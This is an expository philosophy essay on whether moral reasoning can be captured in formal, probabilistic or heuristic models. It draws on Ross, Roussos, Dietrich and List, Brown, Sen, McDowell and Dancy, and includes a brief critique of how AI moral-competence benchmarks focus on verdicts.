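# Can Moral Reasoning Be Captured by Formal, Probabilistic or Heuristic Models?

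## What would it mean to capture moral reasoning in a model?

Moral reasoning is thinking about what one morally ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes it as explicit thinking in which a person responsibly tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. Two related subjects are which moral claims are true and what, if anything, makes them true. Someone who reasons morally takes certain claims for granted and uses them to work out what to do.

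Philosophers, logicians and economists have tried to represent moral reasoning with several formal tools. Logic expresses duties as sentences and uses fixed rules to derive consequences from them. Probability theory represents how strongly a person believes something as a number from 0 to 1, which philosophers call a credence. Fuzzy set theory also uses numbers from 0 to 1, but these are membership degrees, which measure how far something fits a vague term such as "cruel" or "in danger". If you have a credence of 0.7 that a child is out of her depth, looking can move it to 1 or 0, but the degree to which she counts as "in danger" may stay at 0.7 even when you know all the facts. Heuristics are simple rules for making judgements while deliberately ignoring some information, such as "if a life is at stake, drop everything else".

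Whether any of these tools can capture moral reasoning depends on what we want the model to reproduce. In a simple case, you have promised to meet a friend at six, and on the way you see a child drowning in a pond. You can pull the child out, but then you will miss the meeting, and you have no way to warn your friend.

The philosopher W. D. Ross discussed a similar case, in which breaking a promise would let you avert a severe accident. *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent*, a study in medical ethics, retells it. Ross saw two "prima facie duties", to keep promises and to relieve distress, and thought the circumstances could make relieving distress the weightier one. He worried that "prima facie" suggests a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. Many philosophers now speak instead of a pro tanto reason, a consideration that counts for or against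 an act but can be outweighed by others. Your promise is a real, pro tanto reason to keep walking, but the child's life outweighs it.

### Verdicts, reasons and process

A model might reproduce only the verdict, which in this case is to stop and save the child. That can be very easy. The rule "break your promises whenever you are near water" gives the right answer at the pond, and so does a long table that pairs situations with answers.

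Reproducing the reasons is harder. The model has to represent that the promise still counts for something, which is why you owe your friend an explanation afterwards. It also has to represent the child's danger, not the water, as what outweighs the promise. And it should distinguish similar cases when the reasons differ. If your friend had phoned to cancel the meeting, the promise would no longer count, so the child's danger would not have to outweigh anything.

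A model might also aim to capture the process by which a person reaches the verdict. Most people at the pond would run to help without weighing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that explicit reasoning can be a mistake in an emergency. It also reports experiments in which people could offer no defence of their moral intuitions, and others in which the order of the scenarios changed people's judgements, even among professional philosophers. So a model could get the reasons for rescue right and still be wrong about how people decide.

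The difference between verdicts and reasons matters when researchers test the moral competence of AI language models. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reviews the existing tests and finds that they concentrate on predicting verdicts, rely on ready-made scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted, and do too little to check whether a system can tell that it needs more information. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) likewise objects that evaluations mainly measure whether a system matches human judgements. Highlighting the relevant features matters because choosing them is part of moral reasoning. Whoever wrote the pond case had already done much of that reasoning by mentioning the promise and the drowning child and leaving out the colour of your coat.

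A model of moral verdicts, reasons or process can aim to capture either what people judge or what is right. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* makes the usual distinction between normative theories, which concern what we ought to do, and descriptive theories, which concern how moral thinking works. If nearly everyone in a town believes that a promise to a friend comes before a stranger's life, a good descriptive model of the town will predict the verdict that someone should keep such a promise rather than stop to save a stranger, but a normative model that gives the same verdict is wrong.

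The same kind of mathematical model can be used to describe how people choose or to show how they should choose. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, describe a medical experiment in which participants ranked treatments that offered extra years of life either for certain or with a fixed probability and a risk of instant death. The experimenters used the answers to estimate a model of how each participant actually chooses under risk. From it they derived a second model, based on expected utility (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, and added up), which they took to show how the participant should have ranked the treatments. But economists also use expected utility models to describe how people behave. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum holds that such a model is normative because it fits normative facts. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology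 as Modelling*, argues that it is normative because of how someone uses it, since philosophers and economists borrow the same equations from each other unchanged. Roussos's answer seems to suit the medical case better, because the experimenters built the normative model from purely descriptive data.

### Three ways of being bounded

Anything that people can use to decide what to do has limits, and "bounded" can refer to any of three.

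A model may cover only some moral cases. The rule "Save a life before you keep an appointment" settles the pond case but has no bearing on whether you may break a promise to a dying parent.

A model of moral reasoning may have a limited length. A code of conduct, for example, has to fit on a finite number of pages, however many exceptions turn up. Particularists, who hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, doubt that any finite code could be adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as unlikely that a theory's priority rules could cover all contingencies.

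Or the limit may be the computation available. John Stuart Mill conceded that people generally cannot do the calculations utilitarianism calls for, and took comfort in the secondary principles built up through historical experience. R. M. Hare, a later utilitarian, assigned the full calculation to ideally informed "archangels" and contrasted them with the rest of us, whom he called "proletarians".

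These limits vary independently. "Do whatever produces the most happiness overall" is seven words long and applies to every case, yet nobody standing at the pond could compute the answer. A table of a billion situations with their verdicts would be extremely long but quick to consult. Anyone who claims morality is too complicated to model therefore needs to say which kind of complication they mean.

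### Theories and models

In this dispute, a theory is an account that is meant to be true of all cases, so a single counterexample refutes it. A model is a simplified representation built for a particular purpose and range of cases.

Roussos illustrates modelling with a pond of a happier kind. Let N be the number of fish in it, as a fraction of the most it can hold. To predict the population you might adopt this rule:

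N next week = 4 × N × (1 − N)

Under the rule, a pond that is one-tenth full is 0.36 full after one week and about 0.92 full after two, and then crowding brings it down to about 0.29. The rule leaves out fishing and the differences between individual fish, it counts time in whole weeks, and the 4 comes from watching this particular pond. It also has unwanted consequences that nobody should believe, which philosophers of science call artefacts. For example, if the pond starts exactly half full, the rule makes it completely full after one week and empty of fish after two. A competent user needs a "key", like the key of a map, to tell which results apply to the real pond.

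Two models that contradict each other can both be worth keeping because they can serve different purposes. For example, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves, and as separate particles when they study how a drop of ink spreads.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers applies the distinction to ethics. A moral law, as usually conceived, helps to make acts right or wrong. A moral model takes a description of a situation and predicts what is right, but does nothing to make the prediction true. A utilitarian who believes that the right act is whichever one actually turns out best can still use the rule "do what you can foresee will be best" as a model. If the child rescued from the pond grows up to be a tyrant, the supposed law and the model differ on whether the rescue was right, but only the model was useful at the time.

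According to *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (Roussos, 2022), much work in normative ethics can already be interpreted as modelling. *Ethics as Generative Modelling* (Copeland, 2024) builds on this account and identifies its main element as indirect inquiry, in which one studies a stand-in and judges the results relative to one's purpose. Thought experiments fit this description well. The drowning child case, for example, is a stand-in in which there are no other bystanders, there is no telephone, and the rescue is certain to succeed.

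Roussos uses this reading to take a middle position between moral theorists and "anti-theorists". Both sides had borrowed the vocabulary of scientific theories but overlooked the role of models in science. One can reason systematically about promises and rescues without claiming to have found an exceptionless law. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, go further and recommend that ethicists model more often and more knowingly. They write that models are "more local, and less ambitious, than theories". Two people who disagree about first principles can work on the same simplified system, state their principles precisely in it, and find where they diverge. Bykvist and Roussos do not ask anyone to give up other methods.

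In *Whose models?*, Hardman and Hutchinson (2023) object to the work of Wagner, a bioethicist who had applied Roussos's idea to medicine. They point out that ecologists who model a pond already agree on what they can leave out, whereas in ethics what is relevant is itself in dispute, so a model can have an answer built into it unnoticed. They also ask why anybody would study a simplified stand-in when they could examine the real situation, and compare such a person to an archaeologist who turns down a trip in a time machine.

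The complaint about relevance is a serious objection to any model whose builder hides the omissions. It has less force against the use Bykvist and Roussos have in mind, where the omissions are stated openly and an opponent can put the missing feature back to see what changes. The archaeologist comparison is weaker, because many moral questions concern situations that have not arisen yet or are too new for anyone's perception of them to be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether society should enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts.

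### Norms that may only be conveniences

Formal models of rational belief and choice rest on assumptions that textbooks often present as requirements of reason. Colyvan (2013) argues in *Idealisations in normative models* that these assumptions are very often just idealisations that make the models easier to work with, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible.

Beck and Jahn go through the assumptions of expected utility theory one at a time. Transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C) has a good claim to be a real norm. Completeness, which requires you to rank every pair of options, usually does not, and neither does continuity. Continuity requires that whenever you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as getting B for certain.

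In the pond case, let A be that the child lives and you keep your promise, B that the child lives and you break it, and C that the child drowns. Continuity then requires that you accept some nonzero probability of the child drowning in order to keep your promise. Perhaps everyone does accept tiny risks to others for small conveniences, such as driving to dinner. But defending continuity on that basis would take a moral argument, and Beck and Jahn trace the assumption to the mathematical convenience of a smooth utility function. A reader who mistakes it for a norm would conclude that a person who refuses every such gamble is irrational.

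An idealisation can also produce a misleading result. Roussos recalls simulations of majority voting which seemed to show that majority preferences are more likely to form a cycle in larger populations. The simulations assumed that every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. Christian List then proved that with suitable systematic departures from that assumption, however slight, the probability of a cycle falls towards zero as the population grows, so the apparent trend was an artefact of the assumption.

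### What a moral model is checked against

People trust scientific models because they agree with measurements, and it is hard to see what could take the place of measurements in ethics. Powers notes that if a weather model predicts clouds and the sky is clear, the modeller can see the failure, but no one can look up and see whether it was right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. This objection applies only to models of what is right, since researchers can test a model of what people judge to be right by asking them.

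Roussos gives the best reply, proposing that considered judgements are the data. Scientists also give their models noisy readings rather than the facts themselves, and they clean the readings and discard outliers. Reflection corrects and filters moral judgements in a similar way, and a model should fit the remaining ones closely, though not perfectly. The judgement that you should save the child even if you miss an appointment is about as firm a data point as ethics has. On this basis, Beck and Jahn propose a use for the models. A successful one captures the pattern in verdicts we already have good reason to accept and extends it to cases where we have no such verdict, such as one with a smaller danger and a more solemn promise.

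Roussos thinks that this last step needs more support than Beck and Jahn give it. When a scientific model works in known cases, scientists trust it in new ones because they think it has captured a stable mechanism. Beck and Jahn don't offer a moral counterpart to this mechanism, or a way to tell how far a model's domain extends. On their account, even a black-box machine learning system would qualify if it fitted the verdicts, though it would leave the reasons for them unexplained.

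The reply does establish that moral models can be tested against something, but the test is weaker than for weather models, because a thermometer can be checked against a different kind of instrument, while a considered judgement can be checked only by further judgement and argument. An error that everybody shares will therefore go into the data unnoticed. Powers finds an example in Kant, who held that one must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, but also accepted the superiority of husband over wife. Powers treats the second claim as an extra parameter, like one a modeller might add to make the principle fit the views of marriage common at the time. Statisticians call this overfitting. A model with enough adjustable parts will fit any data, including the errors, and then predict badly. Without the extra parameter, Kant's principle would have conflicted with the prevailing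 judgement and given him a reason to doubt that judgement.

Scientists usually hold back part of their data to test the finished model, but Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this or any clear way to choose which cases to hold back. Powers suggests being stricter about which cases a model has to fit, and accepting that it may not fit some of the stranger trolley problems.

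## Can every moral theory be written in a formal system?

Before asking whether a formal system can represent a moral theory, we need a way to write down what the theory permits. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use a rightness function, adapted from the functions economists use to record people's choices. A context K is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] is the set of options available in it. The rightness function R assigns to each context K the set R(K) of permissible options in [K].

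At the pond, [K] contains two options, rescuing the child and walking on, and R(K) contains only the rescue. If two children were drowning and you could reach only one, R(K) might contain two options, one for each child. R(K) can also be empty, meaning that every option is wrong, which philosophers call a moral dilemma.

A complete rightness function amounts to a very long table of verdicts without reasons. It also doesn't distinguish heroic permissible options from merely acceptable ones. To mark this difference, Dietrich and List suggest adding a second function that selects, from the permissible options R(K), those a saint or hero would choose.

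Every theory that gives definite verdicts has a rightness function, since one could in principle list its verdicts. A more useful representation would generate the list from something simpler.

### Every theory as "choose the best outcome"

The best-known proposal is to derive a theory's verdicts from a ranking of outcomes. Consequentialism holds that an act is right exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the total happiness in them, but other consequentialists use different rankings. Because the ranking can vary, some philosophers think they can rewrite any plausible moral theory as a form of consequentialism, which they call "consequentialising" the theory.

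*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, in which the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant are counted among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise gets a negative weight that no benefit of any other kind can offset.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a harder case. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. According to common sense, Abe should keep his promise. But two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so ranking outcomes by overall goodness implies that he should break it. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises,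 so on his ranking it is worse for him to break his word than for two other people to break theirs.

Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that one can consequentialise any plausible theory. He and Dreier have different reasons for wanting to. For Dreier, a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in two notations, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature, so the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Portmore thinks consequentialism has a special appeal, and wants to keep that appeal while avoiding utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts, such as a duty to give up your life for a slight gain in total happiness. He therefore adjusts the ranking of outcomes and the verdicts until they fit together, rather than just reading the ranking off the verdicts, and is prepared to give up some verdicts to do so.

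The online forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* presents an argument for consequentialism based on results like these. According to the argument, consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, while theories based on these cannot account for the importance of consequences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories can also be rewritten in the other direction. Kantians can hold that an act is right when it shows proper respect for humanity, and adding the assumption that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness gives a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. If being able to rewrite other theories in its own terms were evidence for consequentialism, Kantians would have the same evidence for their view.

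### The limits of a single ranking

Brown shows that consequentialising has limits if we define consequentialism strictly. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that, whoever is choosing and whatever the options, the right acts are those with the top-ranked outcomes. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

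- Agent neutrality: the same set of outcomes gets the same verdicts whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

Each of these conditions rules out some familiar moral views. Suppose the choice is between a world in which I violate someone's rights and a world in which you do. A theory that forbids each of us to violate rights requires us to choose different worlds, so it is not agent-neutral. A theory with several absolute prohibitions creates a dilemma whenever a person cannot obey them all.

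Dominance rules out "satisficing" theories, which require only a good enough outcome. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 is still available.

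Dreier responds to the problem of dilemmas by arguing that no plausible theory has them. Another reply allows the ranking to be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another and all three are wrong. Brown rejects circular rankings. He also rejects giving each agent a separate ranking, because the verdicts then fit many different rankings. Nobody ever chooses between an outcome with me as the agent and an outcome with you as the agent, so nothing determines how those two compare, and no single ranking can be identified as "the good". This objection depends on Brown's requirement that there be exactly one ranking. Someone who only wants a formula that reproduces the verdicts can accept several. Brown thinks the limits are good for consequentialists, because a view compatible with every possible set of verdicts would have no content.

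The economist Amartya Sen devised a simpler example that no ranking can handle. At a dinner party your host offers you a big, a medium and a small slice of cake. It would be greedy to take the biggest, so politeness permits the medium and the small:

R({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}

If the big slice has gone, the medium one is now the biggest on offer, and only the small one is permissible:

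R({medium, small}) = {small}

No fixed ranking of the slices can produce both verdicts if the permissible slices are always those that rank at least as high as every slice on offer. The medium slice is permissible when all three are available, so it must rank at least as high as the small one. But it isn't permissible when only the medium and small slices are left, so it must not rank as high as the small one. Allowing the ranking to contain circles doesn't help, because the proof never assumes that it has none. The example also breaks Brown's dominance condition, since the small slice makes the medium one wrong in one situation but not in the other.

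*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes someone who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on learning that chocolate mousse is also available. The switch looks irrational, but a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows the same pattern, and we don't find that odd because we know the guest's reason. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

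A defender of rankings could redescribe the options so that "taking the medium slice when it is the biggest" and "taking the medium slice when there is a bigger one" count as different options. A ranking could then place the first below the second. Dietrich and List reply that if we build the entire context into every option, no option occurs in more than one context. Anyone can then produce a ranking by placing the permissible options in each context above the others, but the ranking merely repeats the verdicts. This is a good objection to complete redescription, but it has less force against a redescription that adds only whether a slice is the biggest on offer, a fact that Dietrich and List's own solution also depends on.

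### Which properties matter, and how they matter

Dietrich and List keep the options simple and represent the reasons separately. They begin with three kinds of properties. On a restaurant menu, being vegetarian is an option property, because a dish has it whatever else is available. Offering at least two dishes is a context property, which belongs to the menu as a whole. Being the highest-calorie dish is a relational property, because it depends on both the dish and the others on the menu.

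They represent a moral theory by a "reasons structure" with two parts. A relevance function, N, specifies which properties matter in each context. A weighing relation specifies which sets of properties outweigh which other sets. To find out what is permissible in a context K, you take each option x and keep only those of its properties that matter there. Call this set N(x, K). Then you compare the sets:

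x is in R(K) if N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every available option y

The weighing relation compares whole sets of properties, so a property's contribution can depend on which other properties are in the set. The relation may also leave some sets incomparable.

In the cake example, Dietrich and List treat politeness as a relevant relational property. We can express it with the property B, "is the biggest slice on offer". Suppose B is the only property that matters in any context, the empty set outweighs {B}, and each set ties with itself. With three slices, the big one has the set {B} and the other two have the empty set, so the medium and small slices tie and both are permissible. Without the big slice, the medium one has {B}, so only the small one is permissible. The same short structure covers a plate of twenty slices. It also permits taking the last slice, which is the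 biggest on offer but has no competitor.

For utilitarianism, the relevant properties are all those of the form "the total welfare is w", and a set with a higher w outweighs a set with a lower one. So {"the total welfare is 15"} outweighs {"the total welfare is 10"}, and the permissible options are those with the most welfare. Brown's satisficing theory needs only the property of having at least 80% of the welfare of every alternative.

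Dietrich and List represent concern for rights in two ways. In both, the relevant properties are the rights violations you would commit. If smaller sets of violations outweigh larger ones, the theory requires you to commit as few as possible. If only the empty set outweighs anything, the theory bans violations. Suppose one of your two options violates one right and the other violates two. The first theory permits the option with one violation, but the second permits neither, so R(K) is empty and you face a dilemma.

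A relational property can also express the idea that it matters who does the killing. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, will kill the other one. A theory that counts only deaths requires Jim to accept. If the theory adds the property "the chooser kills someone" and ranks every set of properties that contains it below every set that does not, Jim must refuse, although ten people will die. When the captain chooses, killing the ten has this property, so the same theory forbids it.

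Some sets of verdicts that seem to go in a circle can also be represented without one. Suppose you can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one, with welfare totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, because more welfare is at stake, but would choose the one over the billions. Dietrich and List add a property of disrespect, which an option has when it leaves someone with a far greater loss than anyone would suffer under an alternative. Saving the billions has this property only when curing the dying person is an option. If any disrespectful option ranks below any respectful one, and welfare decides otherwise, all three verdicts follow from a relation with no circles. When all three options are available, a case the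 verdicts left open, this relation selects saving the 10,000.

### Why representation is cheap

Dietrich and List prove that a rightness function has a reasons structure if and only if it always obeys the following rule. An option must be permissible if, for each of its competitors, there is some context in which an option with the same properties as the original is permissible while an option with the competitor's properties is available.

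The rule's strictness depends on which properties we allow. Imagine that someone tosses a coin for every possible emergency at a pond, and records "rescue" as the only permissible option for heads and "walk on" for tails. If we allow properties that only one option in one context can have, such as "being a rescue at this pond at 5.52 p.m. on 3 May", the resulting rightness function has a reasons structure as well. Wherever the coin came up tails, we stipulate that being that particular act of walking on outweighs being that particular rescue. Dietrich and List show that every logically possible rightness function has a representation of this kind, though such a representation only restates the function's verdicts.

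Dietrich and List respond that before asking whether a set of verdicts has a reasons structure, we must commit, at least provisionally, to a view about which properties could make an act right. We might, for example, admit only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. A set of verdicts can then lack a reasons structure, so finding one is informative. The polite verdicts about cake have no reasons structure that uses only properties of the slices themselves. But Dietrich and List leave the choice of properties open, and people who disagree about morality will often disagree about that choice. Hardman and Hutchinson's complaint that relevance is itself in dispute in ethics applies here too.

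Finding a short representation of a moral theory is much harder than finding one of any length. With a million contexts and two options in each, every context has four possible verdicts, since either option, both or neither may be permissible. Recording the verdicts takes two bits per context, or about 250,000 characters of text for the whole table. There are far fewer short texts than possible tables, so the great majority of rightness functions have no description much shorter than the table itself, and a moral theory that fits on a page is a rare exception. The function produced by coin tosses almost certainly has no such short description.

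A short representation can still be uninformative. For example, a structure could have "is permissible" as its only relevant property, with having it outweighing lacking it. This structure takes one line and fits any rightness function that has no dilemmas, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what is permissible. An informative representation has to use properties that a person can recognise before reaching the verdict, just as you can see which slice is the biggest without knowing any manners. Whether morality has a representation that is both short and informative is a much harder question than whether it has one at all.

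### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two theories can share a rightness function and still disagree about why acts are right. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism reach the same verdicts, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List show that moral theories in general can agree on verdicts while explaining them differently, whether or not Parfit was right about these three.

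Ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interests, has different versions that give the same verdicts in every case. One version makes different properties relevant for different people, so that Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Ben's when Ben is. Another makes the same property relevant for everyone, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing. Dietrich and List prove more generally that if a rightness function has any reasons structure, it has one in which the same properties matter in every context, although these may have to include relational or context properties.

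Dreier thinks it matters little which of two theories we accept if they agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that supports them. A utilitarian and a religious believer may both hold that we should always maximise happiness, the believer because a perfectly good God wills it. If the believer became convinced that God wills the torture of children, he would have to conclude that torturing them is right, but the utilitarian would have no reason to change her mind.

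Consequentialising can also get the order of explanation wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross both held that if broken promises are bad, this is because it is wrong to break them. A consequentialist counterpart reverses this and explains the wrongness by the low rank of the outcome. A review of Portmore's later book *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the related point that a rewritten theory may match the original's verdicts without explaining them plausibly. Portmore answers that any plausible moral theory, and any plausible explanation, will turn out to be consequentialist. That claim needs an independent defence, because matching the verdicts cannot establish it.

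A reasons structure is meant to capture reasons as well as verdicts. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz doubts that it fully captures reasons. Suppose you choose coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue cup because you prefer the taste of coffee. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts your choice equally well. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes one property relevant rather than another. They could define the relevant properties as your reasons, but then they could not use the model to explain what a reason is.

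Swapping the cups need not expose the mistake, because Dietrich and List's relevance function lets different properties matter in different contexts. A modeller could say that colour mattered before the swap and taste afterwards. Excluding cup colour from the admissible properties would prevent this, but colour may be what matters to someone buying cups. The objection is minor for a philosopher formalising a stated theory, because the theory already specifies its reasons. It is more serious for anyone trying to recover the reasons from a list of verdicts.

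Schwarz also argues that some reasons don't belong in such a structure. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella because you value staying dry, and an umbrella keeps you dry when it rains. You don't value the rain itself. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model only reasons that specify what ultimately matters. At the pond, their structure can show that a child's life outweighs a kept promise, but it leaves out the reason you would probably give first for jumping in, which is that the child couldn't swim.

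## Can a finite set of principles cover every exception?

The rule that people must always keep their promises needs an exception for when a life is at stake, as when someone has to break a promise to save a drowning child. It also needs exceptions for promises made under threat and promises to help with a burglary. Generalists, who hold that moral judgement depends on general principles, often think that someone could in principle list every exception, but most particularists expect the exceptions to keep coming.

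The exceptions can themselves have exceptions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except when the self-defence is an overreaction. Particularists suspect that such a series never ends. But an endless series can have a short description, as the even numbers do, so a growing list of exceptions doesn't rule out a finite code that covers them all.

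### From Aristotle to Ross

Aristotle warned against expecting more exactness from ethics than the subject allows, and thought that generalisations about conduct hold only "for the most part". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls him a forefather of particularism, though scholars dispute whether he was a particularist himself. His claim about generalisations does not rule out a longer, more exact one that nobody has yet written down.

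In 1930, W. D. Ross rejected exceptionless principles about what one ought to do overall, but kept exceptionless principles about what counts for or against an act. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes every broken promise wrong. On Ross's view, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but stronger reasons on the other side can still make the act right. If one absolute principle requires an act that another forbids, one of them must be false. Ross's principles can conflict, as they do at the pond, without either being false.

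Ross's duties are therefore defeasible, meaning they settle what to do unless something further defeats them. His list is short, but he left the weighing of duties to judgement, so the list doesn't produce verdicts. In the pond case, it gives the reasons on each side but doesn't establish that the child's life matters more.

### McDowell and the number series

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) considers a kind person who reliably notices what a situation requires. One explanation is that the person knows a general principle, adds a fact about the situation, and deduces what to do. This works only if a set of principles can capture the person's view of how to live. McDowell finds that implausible for any reasonably adult outlook. However carefully you drafted the principles, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck you as wrong, even though you hadn't changed your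 mind.

A critic might answer that rational people are consistent, and that only a formula can settle what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*:

1. Someone who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8. We tend to picture this person's understanding as a mental mechanism that turns out the right numbers as reliably as clockwork.
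2. Everything the person has written or said so far covers only a finite part of the series. It is compatible with going on, after 1000, to 1004 and 1008, and insisting that this is the same thing as before.
3. The evidence therefore never reaches as far as the supposed mechanism. We remain confident that the person will write 1002, but assuming a mechanism adds nothing to our confidence.
4. Our confidence rests instead on the fact that people largely share a sense of what is similar to what. McDowell takes this idea from the philosopher Stanley Cavell.
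5. Following a rule depends on this shared sense even in arithmetic, where a formula exists. So we can't dismiss a moral judgement as irrational merely because it depends on the same sense and has no formula behind it.

McDowell applies the conclusion to moral disputes in which the arguments run out and one person can only say "Don't you see?" His opponents think that either a universal formula could settle such a dispute or there is no correct answer. McDowell rejects both options. He also points out that children see a few examples, hear some talk about them, and go on to new cases. He grants that this is remarkable, but says it would be no less remarkable if they had guessed a universal formula that their teachers couldn't state.

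McDowell's argument from Wittgenstein's points about rule-following removes an objection to the view that ethics cannot be codified, but it doesn't establish the view. Wittgenstein's points apply even to the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which has a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kantians would have no reason to worry if their supreme principle turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic. McDowell's direct evidence against a code is the experience of trying to write one, which shows at most that nobody has succeeded.

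McDowell does identify where a code would be most needed. Suppose you know that a friend is in trouble and that tonight's party will be fun. Either fact could move you to act, and a good person sees the friend's trouble as the one that matters. A ranking of concerns would explain this, but McDowell doubts that anyone could set one in advance for every predicament. He adds that in a virtuous person the fact that matters "silences" the others instead of outweighing them. If that holds at the pond, your promise gives you no reason at all to keep walking, which makes it harder to say why you owe your friend an explanation afterwards.

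### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects even Ross's modest principles. His argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant or count against it in another.

Dancy begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision. The red appearance is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and it no longer gives you even a weak, outweighed reason to believe that the thing is red.

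Reasons for action can behave in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from a person's brow is considerate, but a torturer's sweat gives you no reason to wipe his brow while he works. Dancy also asks what happens if you promise not to keep your next three promises. This case is less persuasive, since a follower of Ross could say that each later promise still gives you some reason to keep it.

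In each case a further fact explains the change. An undercutter removes a reason's force instead of outweighing it. If you promised to meet a friend at six and the friend calls to cancel, your promise no longer gives you a reason to go. An enabler is a fact that must be present for something else to be a reason. Your promise gives you a reason to go only if you made it freely, but the fact that you made it freely is not itself a reason to go.

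Ross's theory requires each feature on his list to count always for an act or always against it. Dancy concludes from holism that a feature can be a reason without counting the same way in every case, and that moral thought therefore doesn't depend on principles like Ross's. He allows that a few features may in fact always count the same way.

Dancy also asks how Ross could learn from one case that a feature counts in every case. The usual answer is that a feature is relevant if it would decide the matter whenever it was the only relevant feature. Dancy replies that any feature passes this test, even the colour of your coat, because we have already supposed that the feature is relevant. Changing "only relevant feature" to "only feature" makes the test absurd, because no act could be kind and have no other features. He compares the test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by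 imagining the match with no other players on the field.

Atomists, who reject holism, can insist that a lie in a bluffing game still counts against what the players do, but that the fun outweighs it. Roger Crisp suggests that lying can count for or against an act while dishonesty always counts against it, and that a lie is wrong when it is dishonest. Particularists reply that a spy can be too honest. Other atomists say that the full reason to keep a promise includes conditions such as its being free and informed, and that this full reason always favours keeping it. Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that the two sides start from different judgements about what the reason in a case is, so examples alone cannot settle the dispute.

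### Writing the exceptions into the principle

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that generalists don't need to win that dispute, because holism is compatible with principles. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, discuss the view that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. We can turn this into a principle:

If an act would give pleasure, and the pleasure is not sadistic, then the fact that it would give pleasure is a reason to do it.

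Pleasure is then a reason to throw a party but not to torment a prisoner. Its contribution varies with context, as holism allows, and one sentence covers the variation. Dietrich and List's relevance function works similarly. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, for whom a person's happiness arguably counts in favour of an act only when the categorical imperative permits both the happiness and the means to it.

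Dancy objects that a principle with added conditions no longer states just the reason. In his view, the reason to keep a promise is that you promised. "You promised, and nobody forced you" guarantees that the statement contains a reason, but the whole statement isn't itself the reason. This is a fair objection to atomists who build the conditions into the reason, but it doesn't apply to the principle about pleasure, which names pleasure as the reason and treats the absence of sadism as an enabler, a condition that allows pleasure to count as a reason.

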